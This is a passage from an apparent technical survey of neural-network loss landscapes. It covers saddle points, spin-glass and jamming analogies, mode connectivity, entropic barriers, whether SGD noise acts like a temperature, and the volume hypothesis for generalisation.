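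The success of SAM is not strong evidence that flatness explains generalisation either. Also in 2023, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether the flattest solutions generalise depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases they provably do. In others, some of them generalise badly, but SAM still finds ones that generalise well.

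## Barriers, saddles and connected valleys in the loss landscape

Flatness describes the neighbourhood of a single solution. Whether training can reach a solution, and move from there to another, depends on the rest of the landscape. Researchers long worried that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima, where the loss is high but every small step raises it further. Physicists had already studied such landscapes in disordered magnets, packed grains and glass, and comparing networks with each of these systems gave predictions that researchers could test.

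### Why high critical points are mostly saddles

A critical point is a weight setting where the slope of the loss is zero. If all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive there, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, and the loss still falls in some directions. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, a critical point of a function of 100 weights would be a minimum with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

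The signs are not independent, but in 2007 Alan Bray and David Dean did the calculation for random Gaussian functions, which have no structure except that nearby points have similar values. The eigenvalues at a critical point follow a semicircular distribution whose centre moves up as the loss falls. Half the directions curve downwards when the centre is at zero, 20 per cent when it has moved up by half the semicircle's radius, and none when it has moved up by the full radius. Nearly all local minima therefore have a loss close to the lowest possible.

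In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested this on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which divides the step in each direction by the curvature. Negative curvature reverses the step, so the method converges to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of directions in which the loss curves downward. But the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues was not a semicircle, and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

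These small eigenvalues matter because gradient descent leaves a saddle slowly where the curvature is weak. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 70 steps. With a curvature of −0.01, it takes about 6,900 steps, and the loss curve looks as if training had reached a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues designed an optimiser that divides by the absolute value of the curvature, which keeps the step pointing downhill. Their evidence on saddles covers only the critical points that Newton's method found in small networks.

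### The spin-glass model and its assumptions

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths and signs, so that no arrangement satisfies all the interactions at once. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, derived a spin-glass energy from a ReLU network. They wrote the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each active path contributes its input times the weights along it. For a network with p layers of weights, their assumptions reduce the loss, apart from constants, to

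E(w) = M^(−(p−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_p} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_p}, with Σ wᵢ² = M.

Here the X are independent Gaussian numbers and M is the pth root of the number of paths. The derivation assumes the following:

- Every path has its own independent input. In a real network, all paths that start at the same pixel share its value.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input and the weights. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active.
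- The network has only about M distinct weights, and all ordered products of p of them occur equally often.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.
- With a hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified with enough margin, a coin flip independent of the output decides whether an example contributes.

For large M, the minima of this energy lie in a narrow band. With p = 3, the lowest minimum is at about −1.657M and the highest at about −1.633M, so the highest is 98.5 per cent as deep as the lowest. To leading order, a model with M = 1,000 has exp(347) critical points, of which only exp(13) are minima. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD stops in this band, and they proved that reaching the global minimum becomes harder as the network grows.

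"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" also reports an experiment that trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths on small images of digits. The wider the networks, the less their test losses varied, even after rescaling. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so searching for the lowest training loss helped less in wide networks. But these networks had one hidden layer, which makes p = 2. The energy is then a quadratic function on a sphere, with only two minima, w and −w, which have equal energy. The experiment therefore shows that wide networks reach similar losses, but it does not test the predicted band.

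*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) points out that the spin-glass formula no longer contains the correct outputs, so the loss would be the same whatever the labels were. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to ReLU but also describes the original assumptions as very strong.

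Kawaguchi proved that, for deep linear networks with squared loss and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. In networks with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian at a saddle can have no negative eigenvalue. With one hidden layer, the loss ½(1 − ab)² has a saddle at a = b = 0 and curves downwards along a = b. Adding a third weight gives ½(1 − abc)², which has no curvature at the origin and decreases only at third order. To extend the theorem to ReLU networks, Kawaguchi kept the assumption that whether a path is active is random and independent of the inputs and weights, which makes the average output that of a linear network.

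### Training compared with a cooling glass

The spin-glass comparison also predicts how training should proceed. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) tested this on four architectures, including ResNet-18, by comparing their training dynamics with those of the p = 3 spin glass after sudden cooling from a very high temperature. They recorded the loss and the mean squared distance the weights moved between a waiting time and a later time.

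A cooled spin glass ages, meaning that the longer it has evolved, the longer it takes to move a given distance. The networks also aged while their loss was falling. Ageing does not require barriers, because it also occurred in a wide one-hidden-layer network of a type that theory predicts has no barriers. In the spin glass, too, ageing on these timescales comes from a growing number of nearly flat directions, which leave the system with fewer and fewer directions that lower its energy.

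The resemblance ended once the training loss was close to zero:

| | Spin glass, p = 3 | Large networks | Network with 10 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy or loss | Above the global minimum | Close to zero | Well above zero |
| Ageing | Continues | Stops when the loss nears zero | Continues |
| Movement after a long wait | Pauses, then resumes | Steady diffusion | Pauses, then resumes |

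The results were therefore consistent with the prediction that training slows down without crossing barriers. The predictions that training gets stuck above the global minimum and that ageing never ends were wrong for large networks but correct for the small one. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjectured that a phase transition separates the two cases. The steady diffusion was less clear in deeper networks, where the noise changed too much during the measurement for a simple correction to work.

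### Jamming and the threshold for fitting the data

Loose grains can move past one another, but above a critical density they cannot avoid touching and the packing becomes rigid, a transition physicists call jamming. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared it to the point at which a network can just fit its data. In their model of grains, two particles that overlap by Δ have energy ½Δ², and particles that don't touch have none. They trained networks with a squared hinge loss, which has the same form if Δ is the amount by which an example falls short of the required margin. The load α = n/N then corresponds to the density.

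Counting directions shows why a large enough network cannot get stuck at a minimum with a small positive loss. Suppose it did, with m of the n training examples still contributing to the loss. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first adds upward curvature along one direction for each of these m examples, so it covers at most m of the N directions in parameter space. The second comes from the curvature of the network's output, and a fraction C₀ of its eigenvalues are negative. At a minimum, the first part must outweigh the negative curvature in all C₀N of these directions, so m must be at least C₀N. Since m cannot exceed n, no such minimum exists if N is larger than n/C₀.

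Geiger and colleagues measured C₀ as about 0.43 for tanh networks, which puts the limit at 2.3 weights per example. For ReLU networks C₀ is about 0.5, but kinks in the loss can hold the weights in place along up to a quarter of the directions, which raises the limit to 4 weights per example. The argument is not a proof, because it relies on the measured C₀ and assumes that the output depends on nearly all the weights. This assumption fails when all of a network's neurons are inactive, and such a network can be stuck at any size.

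On random labels, networks with about 8,000 weights fitted every example up to 2.8 examples per weight. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples per weight jumped from zero to about 0.75. Unsatisfied examples correspond to contacts between jammed particles. The number of contacts per degree of freedom jumps to exactly 1 when spheres jam but can be lower for ellipses, so the networks jam like ellipses. The smallest number of weights that could fit the data, N*, grew in proportion to the number of examples, n, and hardly depended on depth. It was about 0.35 weights per example, far below the 4 at which the argument rules out poor minima.

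For images of handwritten digits, N* was much smaller and grew more slowly than n. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, could not tell whether N* would eventually level off, and the theory doesn't predict how it grows with n. With the more common cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero, the measured threshold also depends on how long training lasts.

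### The peak in test error

Spigler and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, each with five hidden layers, to tell odd digits from even ones. As N grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at N*, and then slowly fell again. Researchers now call this pattern double descent. The lowest test error reached during training had no such peak, so stopping early removes it.

Fitting a straight line to two points shows why models can generalize poorly at the threshold. The line has two weights for two examples, so it must pass through both points exactly. If the inputs are 1.0 and 1.1 and noise shifts the labels by 0.1 in opposite directions, the slope is wrong by 2. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training can find one with smaller weights. Geiger and colleagues later linked the peak in test error to an output function whose size diverges at the threshold.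 They attributed the slow improvement beyond it to smaller random differences between trained networks. When they averaged the outputs of several networks, which reduces these differences directly, performance was best near the threshold.

The peak is at N*, which depends on the data and need not equal the number of examples. The later decline isn't universal, since the test error of a perceptron eventually rises as N grows.

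### Low-loss paths between solutions

Above the threshold, the solutions are connected. In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, studied pairs of networks trained from different random starts. The loss was high on the straight line between each pair, but both groups found curved paths along which it stayed low. This is called mode connectivity. Draxler's method places a chain of points between the two networks, joins them with imaginary springs, and moves each point down the loss at right angles to the chain. It adds points wherever the loss between neighboring points is still too high.

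*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) found that curves of reasonably high accuracy also join networks trained with different methods and initialisations. However, *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports that, at some combinations of batch size and width, even the optimised curve between two networks crossed a high barrier.

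Quynh Nguyen proved that all solutions are connected in very wide networks. As Huang and Deng describe the theorem, it covers networks with piecewise-linear activations and states that the set of weights with a loss below any given value is connected and unbounded. For instance, any two weight settings with a loss below 0.1 are joined by a path along which the loss stays below 0.1. The activation must also be strictly monotonic and able to take any real value. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, meets these conditions, but ordinary ReLU does not.

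Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to the symmetries of the network. Rescaling a ReLU neuron moves the weights along a curve of constant loss that extends to infinity. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, orderings. But reordering produces separate copies of a solution and does not by itself connect them.

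Extra neurons can connect solutions that would otherwise be separated by a barrier. In the two-weight chain with output abx, the solutions with ab = 1 form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through a = 0, where the output is zero. Adding a second hidden neuron with weights c and d changes the output to (ab + cd)x. Starting from a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, the weights can change gradually, keeping ab + cd = 1, until a = b = 0 and c = d = 1. The first neuron's weights can then become negative while c and d return to zero, again keeping ab + cd = 1, so the loss is constant along the whole path to a = b = −1.

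The ordering of neurons partly explains the loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, because averaging their weights mixes neurons that have different functions. In 2023, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues matched the neurons of two independently trained image classifiers before averaging them, and the barrier nearly vanished for wide enough networks.

### Entropic barriers

Noisy training usually stays in one region of the loss landscape, even when low-loss paths connect the solutions. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) propose that this happens because the valley narrows between solutions and noise pushes the weights back towards the wider parts.

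Their simplest example has two variables and the loss ½g(y)x². The bottom of the valley is at x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. At temperature T, noise gives x a variance of T/g(y). The average loss gradient along y is then not zero, and it acts like the slope of an effective potential

V(y) = (T/2) log g(y).

The published formula leaves out the factor of 1/2, which changes the strength of the force but not its direction. Volume gives the same result, since the valley's width is proportional to 1/√g, where g is the curvature. Doubling the curvature in one direction makes a position only 29 per cent less probable, but doubling it in 1,000 directions makes the position less probable by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. A modest change in curvature can therefore create an almost impassable barrier in a large network.

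Di Carlo and colleagues trained 16-layer image classifiers from several random starts and connected the trained networks by paths found with Draxler's method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle. To measure which way SGD pushed networks along a path, they started networks on it, ran 15 SGD steps, moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path, and repeated this many times. Moving the weights back after every step would have removed the push, because the weights need time to spread across the valley.

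The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this raised the loss slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, even after allowing for the larger steps, as expected of a force caused by noise. Momentum and Adam also sped it up.

This is good evidence for a force along these paths, but weaker evidence that such forces confine ordinary training, because SGD without the correction left the path. The path-finding method also selects paths for low loss rather than low curvature, so wider routes may exist. The confinement is compatible with the diffusion Baity-Jesi and colleagues observed if the weights diffuse within a wide region and rarely enter the narrow passages out of it.

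To find out when training settles on a region, Di Carlo and colleagues trained one network for k passes through the data, then trained copies of it on the remaining data in different orders. When k was small, the loss rose along the straight line between the finished copies. For larger k this barrier disappeared, but the curvature still peaked between the copies. They concluded that differences in loss select the region early in training and that entropy matters more later. They compared the two effects using the ratio of the highest to the lowest value along the line, for loss and for curvature. These ratios measure different things, so a larger ratio for curvature does not establish that the entropic force is stronger. They also suggest, but have not tested, that entropic barriers may keep SGD away from solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly.

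## Whether training noise acts like temperature

Earlier sections described how smaller batches and larger learning rates move networks along valleys faster and let trapped networks escape sooner, much as heat would. Langevin dynamics has a temperature by design, but batch noise acts as a temperature in the same sense only if the weights end up following a Gibbs distribution.

### From batch noise to a temperature

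With learning rate η and batches of B examples, one step of SGD is

w ← w − η∇L(w) + ηξ.

Here ξ is the difference between the gradient of the average training loss and the gradient on the batch. If the examples in the batch are independent draws, ξ has mean zero and covariance C(w)/B, where C(w) is the covariance of single-example gradients.

Suppose this covariance is the same at every w and in every direction, so that C is a constant c times the identity matrix. Each step then adds noise of variance η²c/B to every weight. Langevin dynamics that takes steps of size η down the slope of L and samples a distribution proportional to exp(−L/T) adds noise of variance 2ηT. The two agree if

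T = ηc/(2B).

This is the effective temperature T, which corresponds to β = 1/(nT) because the energy is nL. The match also requires small steps. Huang and Deng add that momentum, which carries a fraction m of each step over into the next, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), or 10 for the common setting m = 0.9.

### Changing batch size and learning rate together

For one weight with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, the Gibbs distribution has variance T/h. The exact long-run variance of SGD is ηc/(Bh(2 − ηh)), which is close to T/h when ηh is small. The values below are for h = c = 1.

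| Learning rate η | Batch size B | Gibbs variance | SGD variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00053 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 0.00050 | 0.00063 |
| 1.6 | 1,600 | 0.00050 | 0.00250 |
| 3.2 | 3,200 | 0.00050 | grows without limit |

Quadrupling the batch size alone cuts the temperature to a quarter, and quadrupling the learning rate as well restores it. Each pass through the data then has a quarter as many steps, each four times as long, so training still moves down the slope at about the same rate per pass. Scaling the two together stops working once the steps are long enough to overshoot the minimum.

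Practitioners know this as the linear scaling rule. Priya Goyal and colleagues used it in 2017 to train an image classifier on ImageNet in an hour with very large batches. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, count such results as support for their thermodynamic account of SGD. But the rule's success is weak evidence that SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution, because in the limit of small steps the equation for SGD depends on η and B only through their ratio, whatever the form of C(w). The rule would work equally well if the noise were far stronger in some directions than in others.

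### A thermometer in every direction

Weight fluctuations provide a stricter test. In a Gibbs distribution near a minimum, the curvature times the variance of the weights equals T in every direction, so flatter directions have larger fluctuations. If training noise acts like temperature, measurements in different directions should therefore give the same T.

Training noise probably does not act like a single temperature, because it tends to be larger in directions where the loss has higher curvature. With a squared loss, the gradient for one example is its error times the sensitivity of the output to the weights. The variance c of the noise in a direction is therefore roughly the squared error times the squared sensitivity, and the curvature h is roughly the squared sensitivity alone. If c is proportional to h, the variance of the weights, ηc/(2Bh), does not depend on h, and the weights fluctuate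 equally in all directions. Huang and Deng caution that this alignment of noise with curvature can be a poor approximation in practice.

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, reported an even larger departure from equilibrium. They recorded 2,500 weights of a small digit classifier over ten passes through the data, late in training, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights varied most. Along each direction, they measured the width over which the loss stayed within a factor of e of its value at the solution. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of this width, and so proportional to the square of the curvature. In their explanation, each batch has its own loss function and pulls the weights towards its own minimum like a spring, and the springs are weaker in flat directions. Their theory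 predicts a weaker dependence, with variance inversely proportional to the square of the width. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) also found an inverse relation between variance and flatness for dropout, where the noise comes from randomly switching off neurons.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of Feng and Tu's result to the method. Principal component analysis picks directions by how much the weights varied along them in a particular recording, so a short recording can show large differences even between equivalent directions. Kühn and Rosenow used the eigenvectors of the Hessian instead. They trained an image classifier with about 137,000 weights, then tracked the weights along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature for 20 more passes through the training data.

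The steeper of these directions all had about the same variance, as the theory of aligned noise predicts. Below a certain curvature, the variance was roughly proportional to the curvature, which the paper attributes to shuffling. Training normally uses each example once per pass, so if the weights barely move, the noise adds up to zero over the pass. In a steep direction, the weight returns to the minimum before noise from later batches can cancel noise from earlier ones. In a flat direction, the weight takes many passes to return, so most of the noise cancels first. The crossover curvature is 3(1 − m)/(ηM), where M is the number of batches per pass. It was about 0.43 in the paper's experiment.

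| Case | Variance at curvature h | Temperature reading, h × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs distribution | proportional to 1/h | the same in all directions |
| Kühn and Rosenow, steep directions | constant | proportional to h |
| Kühn and Rosenow, flat directions | proportional to h | proportional to h² |
| Feng and Tu, measured | roughly proportional to h² | roughly proportional to h³ |

The fluctuations in the second and third rows match a theory of SGD well, but not the theory in which SGD has a single temperature. Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract a steady drift before computing the variances, because the weights were still moving. Over longer periods the drift changes, which could make the variance in flat directions larger than they predict.

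### A modified energy and circulating currents

If the loss is flat but the noise varies across weight space, the weights collect where the noise is weak, because their long-run probability density is inversely proportional to the noise variance.

Chaudhari and Soatto proved a general version of this. They assumed that SGD settles into a unique long-run distribution and wrote it as exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2B) and the noise strength included in Φ. SGD then minimises the average of Φ, minus T times the entropy, as in the variational form of the free energy but with Φ in place of the loss. Φ equals the loss, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is the same in all directions. In the three networks they measured, almost all the noise lay in a subspace whose dimension was 0.3 to 2 per cent of the number of weights.

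The weights can also circulate. Suppose the noise always kicks two weights by the same amount, and the loss is much steeper in the second weight than in the first. After a kick to (1, 1), the second weight returns first, so the path back to (0, 0) passes near (1, 0). After a kick to (−1, −1), it passes near (−1, 0). Both loops run clockwise. When Langevin dynamics samples a Gibbs distribution, moves between any two settings are equally frequent in both directions, so there is no net circulation. The loops also disappear if the noise acts independently along the steep and flat directions, even if it is stronger along one of them. Circulation near a minimum therefore depends on a mismatch between noise and curvature.

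To look for circulation, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 passes over the data. The weights showed slow oscillations and stayed correlated over very long times, and the full gradient shrank only about threefold. These results rule out simple random motion around a minimum. They are weaker evidence for closed loops, because a slow drift along flat directions would also produce long correlations. Chaudhari and Soatto also give an example in which the weights circle a saddle instead of settling in a minimum, but they added a rotating force by hand, and the gradient of a loss function cannot contain such a force.

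### Escape from a minimum

With constant, even noise, the time to cross a barrier of height ΔL is roughly proportional to exp(ΔL/T), the Arrhenius law. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) concludes that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, with a strength that depends on batch size and learning rate. Noise aligned with curvature can produce this effect. If one minimum is twice as sharp as another, with an equally high barrier, its effective temperature is twice as high in the direction of escape. If the exponential factor in the escape time is exp(20), or about 490 million, for the flat minimum, it is exp(10), or about 22,000, for the sharp one.

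The noise also grows as the network climbs the barrier, because the errors grow. Suppose the loss is 0.01 at the minimum and 0.1 at the top of the barrier, and the temperature at the minimum is 0.01. At constant temperature, the exponential factor is exp(9), or about 8,100. If the temperature instead rises in proportion to the loss, the exponent is the integral of dL/L from 0.01 to 0.1. This equals log 10, so the factor is only 10. Huang and Deng report that Mori and colleagues derived a law of this type for squared loss, in which the logarithm of the ratio of the losses replaces their difference.

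In both versions, the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to B/η for a given barrier. The earlier experiment on deep linear networks found this proportionality, so it supports escape by noise but does not show that the noise has a constant temperature. Some researchers have also proposed that batch noise produces occasional very large jumps, which would make a basin's width matter more than its depth. Huang and Deng describe the evidence for this as disputed.

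Even a perfect Langevin sampler would not explore the whole landscape in a realistic time. At T = 0.0005, as in the table above, crossing a barrier of only 0.05 takes time proportional to exp(100), or about 10⁴³. Scherlis and Belrose therefore doubt that training samples the full Bayesian posterior, and add that SGD samples with the wrong density even within a single basin. The weaker claim that SGD selects functions roughly in proportion to their volume might still hold.

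### The ideal-gas account

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, extended the comparison to pressure and volume. They studied networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside most modern networks, give many weights this property.

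In such a network the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector and each noisy step makes the vector longer, as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the vector has length r, the gradient is also proportional to 1/r. Let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient in each direction when r = 1. On average, one step then adds η²σ²(N − 1)/r² to r², where N is the number of weights, and weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλr². These balance when

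r⁴ = ησ²(N − 1)/(2λ).

The vector's direction changes as in Langevin dynamics at temperature T = ησ²/(2r²). Substituting this temperature into the balance gives λr²/2 = ((N − 1)/2)T, which has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT.

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Temperature T | ησ²/(2r²) |
| Pressure p | Weight decay λ |
| Volume V | r²/2, half the squared length of the weight vector |
| Gas constant R | (N − 1)/2 |
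| Internal energy U | Average training loss |

Stronger weight decay shrinks the weight vector, as higher pressure compresses a gas. It also raises the temperature, because a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. In ordinary training with a fixed learning rate, T is proportional to √(ηλ) if σ² stays the same, so quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the temperature.

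Sadrtdinov and colleagues first simulated a function of three weights with equal noise in all directions. The average loss and the entropy S matched the exact values for a Gibbs distribution. The length of the weight vector followed the gas law, and the observed states had the lowest, or very nearly the lowest, value of U − TS + pV among those compared. The entropy also stayed constant along a path of settings that corresponds to an adiabatic process, in which a gas exchanges no heat.

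They then trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 photographs for a million steps at each setting. They chose a narrow network partly because in large ones the noise fades as the network comes to fit every example. Since real noise is uneven, the energy had to be Chaudhari and Soatto's Φ, which nobody knows how to calculate for this network, so they could check only two of the predictions. The length of the weight vector was close to the predicted value except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. The entropy obeyed a Maxwell relation, a link between the rates at which thermodynamic quantities change, to within about 3 per cent:

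∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (N − 1)/2.

The Maxwell relation for entropy also follows from scale invariance, without any thermodynamics. Suppose the learning rate is multiplied by 4, the weight decay is divided by 4 and the starting weights are doubled. The gradient halves, so every update is twice as large, and the weights follow the same path at double the size. The entropy must then rise by (N − 1) log 2, which is the Maxwell relation for this change of settings. This would hold even if the weights were far from a Gibbs distribution. The measured agreement on entropy is therefore mainly a check on the entropy estimates, which came from only 1,000 weight vectors per setting and rest on the assumption that their error is about the same everywhere.

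The noise strength σ² also varied. At the strongest weight decay, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the calculated temperature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a real gas, with a correction factor in the gas law, may be a better comparison.

### Forces along directions of equal loss

Noise and finite steps also move the weights along directions in which the loss does not change. The two-weight chain with output abx shows how. Let the correct output be x plus label noise of variance s², and let the inputs have variance 1. If u is the batch average of the error times the input, one step changes a to a + ηub and b to b + ηua. Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies a² − b² by

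1 − η²u².

With infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the starting weights determine which solution training finds. With finite steps, it shrinks whenever u is not zero. Near the solutions, u comes mainly from the label noise and has a mean square of about s²/B. At η = 0.1, s² = 1 and B = 100, a² − b² halves about every 6,900 steps, and the weights drift towards the balanced solution a = b. A Gibbs distribution of the loss with a uniform prior would instead spread evenly over the logarithm of a/b.

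*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) derives this force for networks in general. To first order in η, SGD behaves like smooth descent on the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared batch gradient. The paper calls the added term an effective entropy, although it is not the logarithm of a volume and training tends to lower it. This term removes every continuous symmetry of the loss except those that preserve the length of the weight vector, such as rotations. In a ReLU network without weight decay, it pushes the layers towards equal mean squared gradients. The paper compares this to equipartition, the equal sharing of energy in a system at thermal equilibrium. As the theory predicts, the mean squared gradient of a ResNet-18 rose when its learning rate was cut.

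The balanced solution of the chain is also its flattest, but the force does not always push towards flatness. For a linear network with two inputs and two outputs that learns to copy its inputs, the formula gives the flattest solution when both labels are equally noisy. When the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, it gives a solution whose total curvature is 2.3 times the minimum. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) also concludes that flatness is not always favoured, using an exactly solvable model, and gives the curvature in terms of the data, the depth and the label noise.

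A higher learning rate can even make training less noisy. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, but in a linear model they fluctuated more. A transformer can move to another region where the gradients vary less, which a linear model can't do because it has only one minimum to fluctuate around. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that calling the learning rate a temperature can be misleading. The experiment used Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the result may not apply directly to plain SGD.

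### When temperature is a measured quantity

The temperature of a Bayesian posterior is part of its definition, and the experimenter sets the temperature of Langevin dynamics. SGD has a measurable temperature when different ways of measuring it agree. They agree in the three-weight simulation, where the temperature calculated from the noise also predicts the average loss and the entropy. In Kühn and Rosenow's image classifier they disagree, because the measured temperature is twice as high in a direction that is twice as steep, or four times as high in the flatter range.

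The ratio η/B is still a useful control because it sets the strength of the noise at a given point and predicted how escape times changed in deep linear networks. But calling a trained network hot or cold based on this ratio alone is a figure of speech, because no single temperature then determines how probable one weight setting is relative to another.

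## Whether most networks that fit the data also generalise

SGD does not draw weights from a Gibbs distribution of the loss, but it might still find each kind of solution roughly in proportion to its volume in weight space. If networks with low test error fill most of the low-loss volume, trained networks would generalise simply because such solutions are the easiest to find. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues named this idea the volume hypothesis in 2022.

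### Versions of the hypothesis

Researchers use the name for claims of different strength. In the strongest version, training a network amounts to sampling its weights from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose doubt this and favour a weaker version, in which the probability that SGD ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume. Pakman and colleagues leave training out of the definition and claim only that, among the weight settings with no training errors, those with low test error have most of the prior volume. This could be true even if volume had no effect on where SGD ends, but it would then not explain why trained networks generalise.

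For two low-loss regions A and B, an identity separates the effect of volume from the effect of training:

log(P_A/P_B) = log(V_A/V_B) + log(ρ_A/ρ_B).

Let P be the probability that training ends in a region, V the region's prior volume, and ρ = P/V. The strongest version of the volume hypothesis implies that ρ is the same for any two regions with equal training loss. Scherlis and Belrose also describe a weaker version, in which differences in volume only have to outweigh differences in ρ. Suppose region A generalises, region B does not, and A has 10²⁰⁰ times the volume of B. Even if ρ is 10⁵⁰ times larger for B, SGD ends in A 10¹⁵⁰ times as often as in B.

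### Simplicity bias in random networks

The hypothesis needs an explanation for why good solutions would have more volume. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, looked for an explanation in untrained networks. Their main example was a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

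The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r log 2¹²⁸), which is about 1.1 per cent for r = 1. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would appear twice in ten billion draws. If the formula also holds for the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten.

The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This tendency is called simplicity bias. One informal explanation is that a simple function needs only part of the network, which leaves the other weights free to vary. Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, a simple map given random inputs produces an output x with probability at most 2^(−aK(x) + b), where K(x) approximates the length of the shortest program that generates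 x, and a and b depend only on the map. The theorem implies that any highly probable functions must be simple, but it does not prove that some functions are more probable than others.

Simplicity bias helps a network generalise only when the target function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same network on complex ones, it generalised poorly.

### Why a random guesser can generalise

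With enough simplicity bias, a network could learn without gradient descent. A procedure called guess-and-check repeatedly draws all the weights from the prior until the network fits all n training examples. If the weight settings that compute the true function have prior volume p, one of them turns up after 1/p guesses on average, so the procedure needs at most that many on average. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p candidates, however many weights the network has.

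Two steps turn this into a bound on the test error:

1. The probability that M guesses all miss the true function is (1 − p)^M, which is at most exp(−pM). Choosing M = log(2/δ)/p makes this at most δ/2.
2. A guess with test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability below exp(−εn). The probability that any of the M guesses does so is at most M exp(−εn).

Setting the second probability to δ/2 as well shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted network has a test error of at most

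ε = [log(1/p) + log(2/δ) + log log(2/δ)] / n,

apart from the rounding of M to a whole number. This is the usual bound for a finite class of functions, with 1/p as the size of the class. If p is 10⁻³⁰, 1,000 examples guarantee an error below 7.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to 2024 papers by Yakir Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

The bound depends on the logarithm of 1/p, but the search time depends on 1/p itself, and nobody could make 10³⁰ guesses.

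Valle Pérez and colleagues had used a PAC-Bayes bound that replaces p with V, the prior volume of all the weight settings that fit the training data:

−log(1 − ε) ≤ [log(1/V) + log(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

Here ε is the average test error of solutions drawn at random from the prior. V is at least as large as p, and estimating it does not require knowing the true function. If the labels are coin flips and V is 2⁻ⁿ, the bound is slightly above the true error of one half. To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region almost uniformly.

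### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

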